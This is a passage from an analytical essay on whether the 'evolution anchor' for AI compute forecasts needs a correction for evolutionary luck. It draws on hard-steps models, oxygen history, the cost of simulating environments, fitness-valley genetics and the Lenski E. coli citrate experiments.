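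Mills and colleagues nevertheless doubt that any of the five was improbable. A step can look unique because the other lineages that took it died out, or because the first lineage to take it prevented others from following. They offer this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and do not claim to have refuted it.

For an AI designer, the third criterion has to change. Many things that were necessary for humans to exist are unnecessary for a program:

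- **Life.** A program doesn't need a metabolism, and a computer can already copy files. Shulman and Bostrom note that engineers who run their machines on electricity don't have to reinvent the molecules that supply cells with energy, even though evolving those molecules may have taken a large part of all the selection that ever occurred on Earth.
- **Oxygen-producing photosynthesis.** Humans need it because they breathe oxygen. It is the only one of the five that did not happen in our direct ancestors. Computers don't breathe.
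- **Complex cells.** These most likely arose when a bacterium began to live inside another kind of microbe, an archaeon. Animals consist of such cells, but software does not.
- **Multicellular animals.** An animal combines many cells into one body. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, observes that engineers don't have to design multicellularity because they already have computers.
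- ***Homo sapiens*.** An AI designer does not need the species but does need its mental abilities. This is the only one of the five that the designer clearly has to reproduce in some form.

One part of the origin of life might also be a problem for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom cite Eric Baum, who argued in 2004 that the genome's organisation is itself valuable to an evolutionary search. A good genetic system makes a random change more likely to be useful. Engineers who wanted to evolve programs would need an encoding with the same property, and finding one could be a step with its own c and q. Engineers who used another search method might not need one.

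The evolution anchor counts computation only from the first neurons, at about the fourth step. Life, photosynthesis and complex cells already existed by then, so the anchor needs no correction for luck in those three steps.

The multiplier depends heavily on which step was improbable. Suppose p is 10^-20 and a single step accounts for all of the improbability. If that step was the origin of life, the multiplier is 1. If it came between the first nervous systems and humans, even a blind rerun that started from nerve nets and could continue indefinitely would take more than 10^20 times as much computation as the anchor.

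People who agree that intelligent life is rare can therefore disagree about the multiplier. Carter describes one view on which even the most primitive life depended on hard steps, and another on which primitive life is easy but one or more hard steps separate it from intelligence. On either view, very few planets would produce a civilisation. The first view alone gives an AI forecaster no reason to change the anchor. On the second, the forecaster needs to know whether any of the later hard steps concerned the brain. Carter's original 1983 list, as Mills and colleagues report it, had just two candidates: the genetic code, which an AI designer can probably ignore, and a final breakthrough in the development of the brain, which an AI designer would have to match.

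The popular list also omits the neuron. Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems evolved only once, so they could have been arbitrarily difficult to evolve. They think geology and meteor impacts are unlikely to correspond to any serious problem in AI design, but find it somewhat less implausible that early neurons involve a hidden one. Computer models predict the behaviour of individual neurons impressively well, but they could still omit something subtle that matters.

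There is some evidence that neurons may have evolved by gradual improvement of something that already worked. Mills and colleagues point out that microbes already sense their surroundings with electrically excitable membranes, from which nerve cells later developed, and that animals with a simple net of nerves and no brain can learn. This doesn't show that artificial neurons have every property they need, but it makes it less likely that biological neurons depend on a very improbable invention.

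Mills and colleagues also question whether human intelligence was a hard step. Crows use tools, and wolves, dogs and monkeys can follow another animal's gaze. A comparative review they quote found no higher mental ability in humans without precursors in other species. Humans may be the only species of their kind because they took over the niche. If they drove the Neanderthals to extinction, which researchers still debate, they removed the best evidence that something close to human intelligence could exist in two species at once.

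This weakens the argument from uniqueness, but it doesn't show that the last step was easy. All the ingredients could have been common while the right combination was rare. As Shulman and Bostrom note, no other lineage has reached human-level ability, so getting from the abilities of elephants or crows to those of humans could still have required a difficult innovation.

### Was the step from apes to humans too quick to be hard?

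Timing may help to settle this. Erdil's case for leaving the anchor uncorrected assumes that hard steps rarely happen in as short a time as the last 10 million years of human evolution, so its strength depends on how rare such fast steps are.

Suppose N hard steps all happened, in order, within a habitable period T. Their dates are then distributed as if someone had marked N points at random on a line of length T. The first wait is longer than x only if all N points fall beyond x, which has a probability of (1 − x/T)^N. All the other waits have the same distribution as the first. So for any particular step:

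chance that the wait was shorter than x = 1 − (1 − x/T)^N

The table applies this to six hard steps in 5.5 billion years. Each row uses a different assumed time for when the human step became possible.

| When the human step became possible | Time before humans (million years) | Chance that a hard step would take no longer |
|---|---|---|
| Last common ancestor with chimpanzees | 6 | 0.7% |
| Split from the ancestors of gorillas | 10 | 1% |
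| First primates | 70 | 7% |
| Early mammals | 200 | 20% |
| First nervous systems | 600 | 50% |

The results don't depend much on the choice of six steps. With three steps, the chance is 0.5% for 10 million years and 10% for 200 million, and with twelve it is 2% and 36%. *On the Origin and Evolution of Life in the Galaxy* (2011) reports that a seven-step model fits the estimated dates of the major transitions poorly, because the first three are much closer together than the later ones, and concludes that the best number is below seven.

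These are the chances of a short wait if the step was hard. To estimate the chance that it was hard, we also need an alternative to compare it with. Suppose a forecaster starts at even odds between a hard step and an easy one whose average wait is 10 million years. The easy step has a 63% chance of happening within 10 million years, and the hard one has a 1% chance. If the human step took less than 10 million years, the forecaster should lower the probability that it was hard from 50% to about 2%. If the interval was instead 200 million years, and the easy step's average wait was also 200 million, the probability would fall only to 24%.

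So the timing is strong evidence if the second row of the table applies and weak evidence if the fourth does. Which row applies depends on when the prerequisites of human intelligence were in place. In the hard-steps model, the wait for a step begins when the step first becomes possible, which may be long before the species that takes it exists. A species can therefore take a hard step soon after it appears, just as someone who wins the lottery this week may have been playing for forty years.

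This explains why Shulman and Bostrom draw a weaker conclusion than Erdil. They think the model makes it very unlikely that evolution completed more than one hard step after the human and chimpanzee lineages separated. A single hard step in that time could be the human step itself, completed after a wait of hundreds of millions of years. Under the model, the probability of another hard step so shortly before it is 0.7%. Shulman likewise thinks there was probably no more than one hard step since the first primates. Erdil's conclusion requires that there were none, which means he has to assume that the step became possible only when apes existed.

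He could be right. Perhaps a human mind requires an ape's large brain, dexterous hands and complicated social life, and these developed by steady improvement. If so, human intelligence could not have evolved until about 10 million years ago, and it then evolved almost at once.

But the prerequisites may be much older. If early mammals already had the potential for language that Hanson attributes to them, the fourth row is closer to the truth. An even earlier date, with a single hard step taking the entire time from the first neurons to humans, would also fit the hard-steps model well. In that model, the m-th of n steps should occur on average after a fraction m/(n + 1) of the habitable period. With six steps in 5.5 billion years, we should expect the fifth after about 3.9 billion years and the sixth after about 4.7 billion. If Earth has 1.1 billion habitable years left, the first nervous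 systems appeared after about 3.8 billion years and humans after about 4.4 billion.

If crows, elephants and apes all have the ingredients of a human mind, then those ingredients are not hard to evolve. But the longer such animals existed before anything like a human evolved, the harder it seems to combine the ingredients, unless the animals had little to gain from the combination.

Changes in the environment complicate the test further. Mills and colleagues estimate that the atmosphere has contained enough oxygen for humans for only about the last 0.4 billion years. If so, the window for the human step is about 1.5 billion years long, including the 1.1 billion still to come. If this was the one hard step remaining when the window opened, it was equally likely to happen at any time in it, and the chance of it happening in the first 0.4 billion years was about 27%. The date of our arrival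 would then be no reason to think the step was easy.

Shulman points out that if Erdil is right, there may be little warning between an AI as capable as a mouse or a chimpanzee and one as capable as a human. If a hard step separates the two, engineers might instead match an animal's abilities with a modest amount of computation and then make no progress for a long time.

Engineers would get stuck, however, only if they faced the same obstacle that delayed evolution. Perhaps animals had most of the ingredients for intelligence for 200 million years, but the last improvements were never worth the extra food they required. In that case, an engineer could reward those improvements from the start. But if the delay was long because only a tiny fraction of brain architectures can support human thought, the engineer would have to find one of them too.

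## What if the rare thing was an event in the environment?

Intelligence may rarely evolve because few planets have the right conditions, such as plenty of oxygen, a steady climate, or a mass extinction at the right time. Engineers choose the conditions in their simulation, so this kind of rarity is little reason to raise the evolution anchor. Shulman and Bostrom therefore doubt that geology or meteor impacts would correspond to serious problems for AI designers.

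Asteroid impacts are a simple example. Suppose an impact wipes out every animal with a nervous system once per 100 million years on average. Nervous systems have existed on Earth for about 600 million years, and the chance of going that long without such an impact would be e^-6, or about one in 400. On most planets, an impact would wipe out these animals long before anything like a human evolved. Engineers can prevent this by leaving asteroids out of the simulation.

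Shulman and Bostrom discuss such resets as an objection to Carter's model, which treats each completed step as permanent. They think the effect is modest at plausible rates of catastrophe. Long quiet periods are rare, but a planet that has one is much more likely to complete several hard steps, so observers would tend to find an unusually long quiet period in their own past.

They also point out that we can't detect this kind of luck from animals evolving the same ability separately. Crows, elephants and octopuses all became clever on the same planet and benefited from whatever was unusual about it, so the evidence has to come from Earth's history.

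### Did the environment delay human evolution?

Carter argued from humanity's late arrival that intelligence rarely evolves. He rejected the alternative, that it evolves quickly, partly because he could think of no reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. Mills and colleagues answer that earth scientists can easily think of reasons. In their model, which has no hard steps, each major transition became likely once the environment allowed it, and humans evolved late because Earth took a long time to develop the conditions they need.

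Their main example is oxygen. Earth's atmosphere contained almost none for the first half of the planet's history, and the oxygen level did not settle near its present value until 91% of that history had passed. The table gives their estimates of the least oxygen each transition required.

| Transition | Oxygen needed, as a share of today's level | When the atmosphere had enough |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | 0.001–0.4% | By 2.2 billion years ago, perhaps earlier |
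| Animals | 0.1–1% | Disputed; perhaps long before animals, perhaps only shortly before |
| Humans | 53–59% | Reliably from about 0.4 billion years ago |
| Open fires, and so industry | 88% | At about the same time |

The human figure comes from the air at the highest permanent settlements. The figure for animals is much less certain, and animals may need less oxygen to survive than they needed to evolve. In one experiment that Mills and colleagues describe, clusters of yeast cells, a simple model of a many-celled body, became much larger with no oxygen and with 72% of today's level, but stayed near their original size at 27%. A moderate amount of oxygen might therefore have held back large bodies. The experiment may not apply to animals, though, because their single-celled ancestors probably had flagella, whip-like structures that could have moved oxygen-carrying water through a colony.

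A rise in oxygen can't explain the timing of the two earliest candidate steps, the origin of life and oxygen-producing photosynthesis, because both came before it. Life may have been unable to start until Earth had oceans and sterilising impacts had stopped. Heat may have delayed photosynthesis. Some evidence suggests that the early sea was above 70°C, which is about the limit for the bacteria that produce oxygen. Many climate modellers think the sea was much cooler, in which case photosynthesis may have depended on something else, such as the amount of land and fresh water.

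If the environment delayed humans in this way, their late arrival is no longer evidence for a small p. But it doesn't follow that p is large. Mills and colleagues stress that a suitable environment removes an obstacle to an innovation but doesn't explain how the innovation happens. They don't claim that *Homo sapiens* was bound to evolve, and they don't know whether the environmental changes were themselves likely.

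On Earth, the first great rise in oxygen may have come within about 100,000 years of the start of photosynthesis, or hundreds of millions of years later. Mills and colleagues argue that in either case it needed only time. On a planet with a different mass or chemical composition, rocks and gases might remove oxygen as fast as living things produced it, so it would never build up in the atmosphere. If most planets are like that, intelligence could be extremely rare even if every biological step is easy.

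Whether oxygen usually accumulates hardly matters to an AI forecaster, though it matters to astronomers looking for life. If it does accumulate and the biological steps are easy, p is high and the anchor needs no correction. If it doesn't, p is low for a reason unrelated to software.

### Why an easy step might seem to have happened only once

If none of the major transitions was improbable, something else must explain why each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer two explanations, lost lineages and blocked niches, which rest on different kinds of evidence.

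Some of the evidence for lost lineages comes from the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij, who found in 2006 that innovations that seem unique tend to be older than those that evolved repeatedly. This is what one would expect if evidence of other cases is lost over time. He also looked at groups that had separately evolved the same fairly recent innovation, such as a tooth-like spine on the shells of predatory snails. Of the groups with a fossil record, 50–75% contained five species or fewer. Groups that small can easily die out and leave no trace.

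For example, plants and algae inherited the parts of their cells that carry out photosynthesis from a bacterium that an ancestor absorbed more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought that this had happened only once, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired similar structures from a different bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived a billion years earlier and died out, nobody would know that this had happened twice.

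Blocked niches are harder to demonstrate because the evidence would be organisms that never evolved. Bacteria evolved ways to get energy from light at least twice, using two different families of pigments. Anthony Burnetti and William Ratcliff modelled the two systems and concluded that one makes better use of the available light and the other of protein. Neither can take over the whole niche, but each can keep out newcomers that resemble it. A third system might therefore be missing because it could not compete, even if it could evolve easily.

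A successful organism can also destroy the conditions that produced it. Life probably began in an atmosphere without oxygen, which photosynthesis later added, so life could hardly begin again in the same way. Mills and colleagues think such explanations could account for all five of the popular candidates for hard steps, but some are better supported than others. For example, some biologists consider it ecologically naive to think that the ancestors of today's complex cells drove all their near relatives to extinction.

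Blocked niches can also make intelligence rarer. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve easily but that few kinds can develop into a human-level brain, and that the first kind to appear keeps the others out. A planet would then have only one chance to get a suitable kind. If one kind in a million is suitable, p is at most one in a million. The dates of the major transitions would look normal, because evolution takes its normal course on the planets where intelligence evolves.

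Engineers could remove the first kind of nervous system from the niche using almost no compute, but finding out which kind to put there instead could take a lot. If they could recognise a dead end from a single twenty-year upbringing of a human-sized brain, a million trials would take 6 × 10^29 FLOP, far below the anchor. If they could recognise it only after hundreds of millions of simulated years, each trial could take nearly as much compute as the whole anchor.

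### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson replied to the paper in a blog post, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, which he updated in February 2025 when *Science Advances* published the paper's final version. He grants that any one of the known transitions might have waited for oxygen or some other condition. But he thinks the model leaves two facts unexplained.

The gaps between the transitions are roughly equal to each other and to the time Earth will remain habitable. Hanson considers this a remarkable coincidence unless there were several hard steps.

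The roughly equal gaps are weak evidence. If five hard steps happened at random dates, as the model implies, the longest of the four gaps between them would be at most three times the shortest only about 10% of the time. Five environmental changes at random dates would produce such even gaps just as often. The match between the gaps and the time life on Earth has left is a better argument, because chemistry and geology control the rise of oxygen while the sun controls when life on Earth ends. Mills and colleagues say it is unclear whether Earth's environment changed at a rapid, typical or slow pace, so their model doesn't yet predict this match.

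The other fact is that the universe looks empty. If no biological step is hard, something else must explain this, and Hanson suggests a very improbable "try-once" step. The published paper mentions that a planet's starting conditions might be such a step. But it also predicts that signs of technology will be common on old enough Earth-like planets if there are no hard steps of any kind. Hanson replies that the great improbability would then have to lie in the future, between a civilisation like ours and one that visibly spreads through space.

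If he is right about that, the emptiness of the universe is no reason to raise the anchor. The anchor covers the computation needed to reach human-level intelligence, so it would not be affected by a later obstacle to space travel or by unsuitable starting conditions on most planets. Hanson himself prefers an explanation with three to nine hard steps, and whether those would raise the anchor depends on what the steps were.

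### The end-Cretaceous impact

The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago might be an example of environmental luck after nervous systems had evolved. The usual measure in this debate is relative brain size, which compares the size of an animal's brain with the size expected for its body weight. In some older compilations of fossils, the highest relative brain sizes on land barely rose during the 186 million years of the Mesozoic era, when dinosaurs became dominant, and began to rise after the impact.

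One explanation is that ecosystems dominated by dinosaurs made it hard for more intelligent animals to evolve. If so, human intelligence required an impact large enough to remove the dinosaurs but too small to kill every lineage that could replace them. If only one planet in a thousand has such an impact at the right time, p would be a thousand times smaller. The evidence from crows and elephants would also be weaker, because they may have evolved large brains only because of the same impact.

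Octopuses are a possible check on this, because they live in the sea and their ancestors separated from ours at least 560 million years ago. But the extinction also changed life in the sea, killing the ammonites, which were shelled relatives of the octopus. Brains rarely fossilise, so we can't tell whether octopus brains grew before or after the extinction.

Fossil mammals fit only part of the explanation. Ornella Bertrand and colleagues, in *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (2022), used CT scans of skulls to measure the brains of mammals from the Paleocene, roughly the first ten million years after the impact. The relative brain size of placental mammals, the group that includes humans, fell at first because their bodies grew faster than their brains. Several lineages separately evolved much larger brains, but only in the next epoch, the Eocene,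 and most of the growth was in regions that process the senses. Bertrand and colleagues argue that the survivors first grew large to fill the empty niches, and that bigger brains became an advantage later, when ecosystems were full and competition was more intense.

Removing the dinosaurs did not immediately favour larger brains. It may still have been necessary, since it gave mammals access to niches for large animals, but the competition that followed seems to have mattered too. We can't tell whether mammals or some group of dinosaurs would eventually have evolved larger brains without the impact. Several lineages evolved larger brains separately, which suggests that, in the right ecosystem, this change did not require a rare mutation. This is weaker evidence about the later step to human intelligence, which happened in only one surviving lineage.

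An engineer could create the same opportunity by deleting the dominant species. If the impact was the only lucky event, the compute multiplier would be about 1, even if only one planet in a thousand had such an impact. But the engineer would need to know that deleting the species would help and that the survivors would then need competition.

### When engineers don't know which condition mattered

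Engineers who don't know which conditions favour intelligence have to search for them. The cost is the number of settings they try multiplied by the cost of each try:

cost of the search = settings tried × cost per try

Suppose ten features of the environment might matter, such as how scarce food is, how large groups are and how many predators there are. If each feature can be high or low, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible environments. If only one of them works, and getting some of the features right gives no clue, the engineers will need about 500 tries on average and 1,024 at worst. At 10^36 FLOP per try, the worst case is about 10^39 FLOP, well below the anchor. If every try is a complete rerun of evolution at 10^41 FLOP, the worst case is about 10^44 FLOP, a thousand times the anchor.

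The search takes far fewer runs if each feature has its own measurable effect. The engineers could run one environment as a baseline, change one feature at a time, and find the best combination after 11 runs. If there are many features and they work only in combination, the search takes many more runs, because 20 features with three settings each make about 3.5 billion possible environments.

Engineers could also stop unpromising runs early. Suppose they run all 1,024 environments for 1% of the full length, continue the best hundred to 10%, and finish the best ten. This would take about as much computation as 28 complete runs, instead of 1,024.

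Stopping unpromising runs works only if early results predict later ones, and mammal fossils suggest they might not. An operator who judged environments by relative brain size a few million years after the impact would have seen it falling, and might have stopped the run that eventually produced humans. A better test might have been whether large mammals were spreading into new niches, but the operator would have had to know in advance that this mattered.

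The multiplier for an environmental cause should depend on how many settings the engineers would have to test. That number need not be related to the rarity of suitable planets, so p is a poor guide to it. If only one planet in a billion has enough oxygen, engineers don't need a billion tries, because their simulated animals need not breathe. But they could still need many tries to find out how to reproduce the right kind of competition between animals, even if half of all planets have it.

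### What would it cost to simulate the environment?

The base compute for a rerun may also exceed 10^41 FLOP, because the anchor counts only what happens inside nervous systems. Sempere (2022) objects in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that a simulation also has to supply what the animals see and touch. He cites Alex Guzey's remark that nobody can know how to make the neurons fire without computing the environment they respond to. Jennifer Lin, as summarised by Ahuja and Schmidt, makes a similar criticism and adds that the simulated brains would need bodies, or at least senses and some means of acting. She thinks the environment could take up a significant part of the total compute but gives no figure.

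The estimates vary enormously with the amount of detail. Ahuja and Schmidt reported the figures in the table, except those in the third and fifth rows. Those two are calculations that apply their figure for Minecraft to Cotra's assumptions about time and population, not published estimates.

| What the computation covers | FLOP |
|---|---|
| One computer that can run Minecraft, for a billion years | 5 × 10^27 |
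| One computer that can run a global weather model, for a billion years | 4 × 10^29 |
| A Minecraft computer for every 10-metre square of Earth's surface | 2.5 × 10^40 |
| All the computation that Earth's energy supply could have supported, as estimated by Ege Erdil | 10^45 |
| A separate Minecraft computer for each of 10^21 animals | 5 × 10^48 |
| Every atom in humans, with an allowance for other life and the environment | 10^60 |

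The first two figures are low because each is for a single computer serving the whole planet. Using one computer for every 10-metre square would provide a fairly detailed world and raise the anchor by only a quarter. But 10^21 worms would have to share those computers, so each would get about 2,500 FLOP per second, less than its nervous system performs. If every worm needed its own world with Minecraft's level of detail, the environment would take about fifty million times as much computation as the brains.

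Erdil instead bases his figure on the energy that reaches Earth from the sun and the theoretical minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. He then reduces the result greatly, because real physical systems use far more energy than that minimum and evolution used only part of the sun's energy. This gives about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that this may not be an upper limit on the computation a simulation needs, because simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself.

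They are also sceptical of the atomic estimate. They think its assumption of one FLOP per second for each atom is much too low, and they find it arbitrary to multiply the result by a million to allow for everything except humans. On the other hand, not every atom in a human body can have mattered to the evolution of intelligence.

The useful question is how coarse a world could be and still produce intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt worked on it for about fifteen hours and made little progress. They also noticed that an answer would change the meaning of the anchor. The anchor is appealing because it describes what evolution did, but an estimate based on a smaller, simpler world would rest on speculation about whether intelligence could have evolved there.

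Cotra expected the model to account for most of the computation. Programs that played video games already took about as much computation as the games themselves, and larger programs could still learn to play the same games better. Supplying text and images takes almost no computation. She was less confident about rich simulated worlds. Lin doesn't expect the environment to be a technological bottleneck, given the state of virtual reality.

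These replies are reasonable if engineers may choose any environment that works, but they don't justify using the evolution anchor as an estimate of the compute needed to rerun evolution faithfully. Sempere notes that his concern matters most to people who give the anchor a lot of weight. It applies particularly to those who trust the anchor because evolution is known to have worked once.

The cost of the environment is separate from the correction for luck:

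total cost = compute multiplier × (cost of brains + cost of environment)

If simulating the environment takes as much computation as simulating the brains, the total for one run doubles to 2 × 10^41 FLOP. This is true however rarely intelligence evolves, because even a run that is certain to succeed needs an environment for its animals. But if engineers have to repeat the simulation, the computation for each run is multiplied by the number of runs. If a detailed environment raised one run to 10^45 FLOP, running all 1,024 environments to the end would take about 10^48 FLOP.

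## What if the rare thing was a mutation?

A planet could have a suitable environment and still never get a mutation that intelligence requires. For intelligence to evolve, the mutation has to happen by accident in an animal that survives and breeds, but an engineer can make it on purpose if they know what to change or can test enough candidates.

### Why a small change can take evolution so long

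A useful change to one letter of DNA rarely takes long to evolve. In a population of a million, a mutation with a 10^-8 chance of occurring per birth appears about once every 100 generations. Most new mutants leave no lasting descendants, even when the mutation helps. If the mutation gives its carriers 1% more offspring, about one mutant in 100 founds a lineage that takes over the population, so the average wait is about 10,000 generations.

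The wait can be far longer if an improvement needs two mutations and the first brings no benefit. Selection then does nothing to spread the first one. Nearly every lineage that carries it dies out by chance, and the second mutation has to occur in one of the few that last. Biologists call this stochastic tunnelling when the second mutation arises while carriers of the first are still a minority. *Crossing a fitness valley as a metastable transition* (2018) credits the idea to Gillespie and the name to Iwasa and colleagues. When the first mutation is neutral, the standard approximation is:

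successful crossings per generation ≈ Nμ × √(μs)

Nμ is the number of new first mutants per generation, and √(μs) is the chance that any one mutant's lineage leads to success. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* also builds its more general formula from the rate at which first mutants arise and their chance of success.

The square root comes from how long neutral lineages last. A neutral lineage has a chance of about 1/t of lasting t generations. One that does will have about t living members by then, and will have included about t² organisms in total. Each has a chance μ of getting the second mutation, and the resulting double mutant has a chance of about s of taking over. The lineage is therefore likely to succeed once t² reaches 1/(μs), after 1/√(μs) generations. Its chance of lasting that long is about √(μs).

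If N = 10^6, μ = 10^-8 and s = 0.01, a first mutant appears every 100 generations, and one in 100,000 of these mutants leads to success. The average wait is 10^7 generations, or ten million years for an animal that breeds once a year, and 10^13 organisms are born in that time.

The formula holds only if the population is larger than about 1/√(μs), which is 100,000 here. In a smaller population, the first mutation usually has to spread to every member by chance before the second one occurs, and the wait is about 1/μ, or 10^8 generations. *The pace of evolution across fitness valleys* (2010) finds that the second mutation can occur before or after the first has spread to every member when μ is between 1/N² and 1/N, as it is in this example. The first mutation doesn't have to be exactly neutral. *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* extends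 its results for neutral first mutations to weakly beneficial ones.

The table shows how much the wait depends on the effect of the first mutation. The figures are calculated from the same theory, with the values of N, μ and s above.

| Effect of the first mutation on its carriers | Approximate wait for both (generations) |
|---|---|
| 1% more offspring | 2 × 10^4 |
| None | 10^7 |
| 1% fewer offspring | 10^10 |

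In all three rows, the finished change is two letters of DNA, so we can't use the size of a genetic difference to estimate how long it took to evolve.

These waits are for one particular pair of mutations. If a thousand different pairs would give the same improvement, the wait is a thousand times shorter. Many different mutations can often produce the same result. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount 2018) reviews experiments that rerun evolution in the laboratory, and finds that the same genes often change in different runs, but the exact mutations are less often the same. A rare mutation can therefore make p small only if few other mutations would have had the same effect.

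### The same change as an engineering problem

Suppose an engineer knows that two changes to a particular gene of 1,000 letters would produce the improvement, but not which two. There are 499,500 pairs of positions, and each letter can change to any of three others, which gives about 4.5 million possible pairs of changes. That is about two million times fewer than the 10^13 organisms that evolution needed. Even if testing each pair required running a human-sized brain for its first twenty years, at 6 × 10^23 FLOP per test, testing them all would take about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, far below the anchor.

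This comparison depends above all on the engineer knowing which gene to change. The genome of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* has about 4.6 million letters, and there are about 10^14 ways to change two of them. An engineer who didn't know the gene and had to test every one would need ten times as many tests as evolution needed organisms. The comparison also assumes that the improvement comes from replacing single letters, although mutations can copy, delete and move stretches of DNA too.

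The engineer also needs a test that detects the improvement. If the test shows nothing until both changes are present, the engineer may have to try all 4.5 million pairs. But if the first change has a measurable effect of its own, even one that would be useless in the wild, the engineer can keep it and look for the second, so about 6,000 tests are enough to find both.

### Citrate use in *E. coli*

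The best laboratory evidence on how much a goal speeds up the search for a rare mutation comes from bacteria. In 1988 Richard Lenski started an experiment with twelve identical populations of *E. coli*. Every day, his laboratory moves a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose and about twelve times as many molecules of citrate. The citrate is left over from a 1950 recipe designed for isolating mutants with penicillin (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*). *E. coli* can't normally feed on citrate when oxygen is present, because *citT*, its gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, is active only without oxygen.

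After about 31,000 generations, or 15 years, bacteria in one of the twelve populations began to use the citrate. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) first reported this. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) traced it to a duplicated stretch of 2,933 DNA letters. The duplication put a copy of *citT* next to a promoter (a piece of DNA that switches genes on) that works in the presence of oxygen. In the ancestral strain, mutations that allowed citrate use were too rare to measure, with an upper limit of 3.6 × 10^-13 per cell per generation.

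The new ability was almost useless at first. When Blount and colleagues gave a later strain a single active copy of *citT*, the cells didn't start growing on citrate until more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out, and then grew only erratically. Lenski's routine would have diluted them into fresh glucose long before that. The engineered cells still had an advantage of about 1% over their parent strain. In the original population, descendants with more copies of the rearranged gene used citrate better, and they dominated by 33,000 generations.

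Lenski's laboratory freezes samples as the experiment goes on, so his team could restart evolution from different points in the population's history. They did this with 270 clones, each descended from a single cell. Thirteen of the clones, all from generation 20,000 or later, produced a total of 17 citrate-using mutants. Ancestry mattered even among the later clones. In the branch that had originally produced citrate users, 8 of 37 clones produced them again, compared with 2 of 55 and 2 of 97 in two neighbouring branches. Blount and colleagues conclude that at least two earlier mutations had made citrate use more likely to evolve.

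### The faster experiment

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, suspected that Lenski's routine had caused the long wait. They knew of a 1982 experiment in which Barry Hall had tried to get *E. coli* to live on a different substance. After 14 days his bacteria were growing on the citrate in the liquid instead.

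Van Hofwegen and colleagues fed some of their bacteria only citrate. They gave others a little glucose or glycerol as well, enough for about six generations of growth, and moved them to fresh liquid once a week instead of once a day. For most of each week, only cells that could use citrate could grow. The experiments produced 46 independent citrate-using mutants. The earliest appeared after about 12 generations, and mutants that used citrate well appeared within 100.

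Comparing 12 generations with 31,000 exaggerates the difference, because the quickest results came from a different strain, K-12. K-12 can take back succinate, which the *citT* protein pushes out of the cell in exchange for citrate, but Lenski's strain has a defect in how it handles succinate. With citrate at the level Lenski used, 15 of 16 flasks of K-12 produced citrate users within nine weeks, compared with 6 of 12 flasks of Lenski's strain. The mutants of Lenski's strain used citrate only weakly, and the researchers did not continue the experiment to see whether the mutants would improve.

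The fair comparison is therefore between two ways of evolving weak citrate use in the same strain. Under direct selection, half the flasks evolved it in nine weeks, or about 54 generations, whereas under Lenski's routine one population in twelve did so in about 31,000 generations. Direct selection reduced the number of generations by a factor of several hundred and the time by a factor of nearly 90.

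### What the two sides dispute

Van Hofwegen and colleagues conclude that the rarity of citrate use was an artefact of Lenski's conditions. Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016), in *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, suggest a mechanism. Cells often acquire extra copies of the region around *citT*, which may let them use a little citrate when crowding has used up the oxygen. But they lose them easily, at about 1% per cell per generation, and the copies probably slow growth on glucose. With daily transfers, the copies are useful for only part of each day and a burden for the rest. With weekly transfers, cells carrying the copies have time to multiply, which makes it more likely that one of them will get the rare rearrangement that switches the gene on. On this account, citrate use did not depend on an earlier preparatory mutation.

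Blount and Lenski replied in a blog post, which Sandwalk's *An Intelligent Design Creationist disputes the evolution of citrate utilization* (2016) quotes at length. They point out that their own replays had sometimes produced citrate users within weeks, given the right genetic background and plates containing only citrate. They accept the new data, but say that faster evolution under other conditions doesn't make citrate use less rare under theirs. Much of their anger concerns a claim that no new genetic information had evolved, which has no bearing on how long a search takes. (Minnich is a fellow of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design.)

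Leon and colleagues directly tested how much the genetic background matters. They inserted an active copy of *citT* into Lenski's ancestral strain and into 23 strains from later in the same population's history. It gave the ancestor an advantage of about 1%, close to the smallest effect they could detect. It was harmful in 11 of the 23 later strains, and reduced fitness by more than 20% in five of those.

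So citrate use was probably slightly beneficial from the beginning. Leon and colleagues think it didn't spread because other mutations were much more beneficial, and the cells that had them drove the weak citrate users to extinction. Some of those successful mutations then made citrate use harmful. Citrate use could evolve only after further mutations had restored its benefit and competition had slowed. According to *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, one of the mutations that helped was originally useful because it improved growth on acetate, and it later helped save the first weak citrate users from extinction.

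Minnich and Hovde (2025) still reject this account in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*. They argue that Lenski's strain needed one change to switch on *citT*, with a probability of about 10^-5, and another to make up for the succinate defect, with a probability of about 10^-9. The chance of both is 10^-14, and about 10^14 cells had lived in the experiment by the time citrate use evolved. They take this match as evidence that no preparatory mutations were needed. But multiplying the probabilities assumes that the changes had to arise together. Weak citrate users existed more than a thousand generations before strong ones took over, and even the weak ones took nearly all of the 31,000 generations to appear.

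Part of the disagreement is about what "contingency" means. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* notes that it can mean either an unlikely event or an event that is quite likely once an earlier one it depends on has happened. Citrate use can depend on earlier mutations when cultures are transferred daily and still evolve easily when they are transferred weekly.

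A forecaster can use the result without settling the dispute, because neither side doubts that direct selection produces citrate users quickly. The ancestral strain of Lenski's twelve populations evolved a weak form of citrate use in about 54 generations once conditions favored it. Someone who had seen only those twelve populations might have concluded that citrate use was nearly out of reach for *E. coli*. Changing the conditions greatly raised q, the chance that a trial succeeds.

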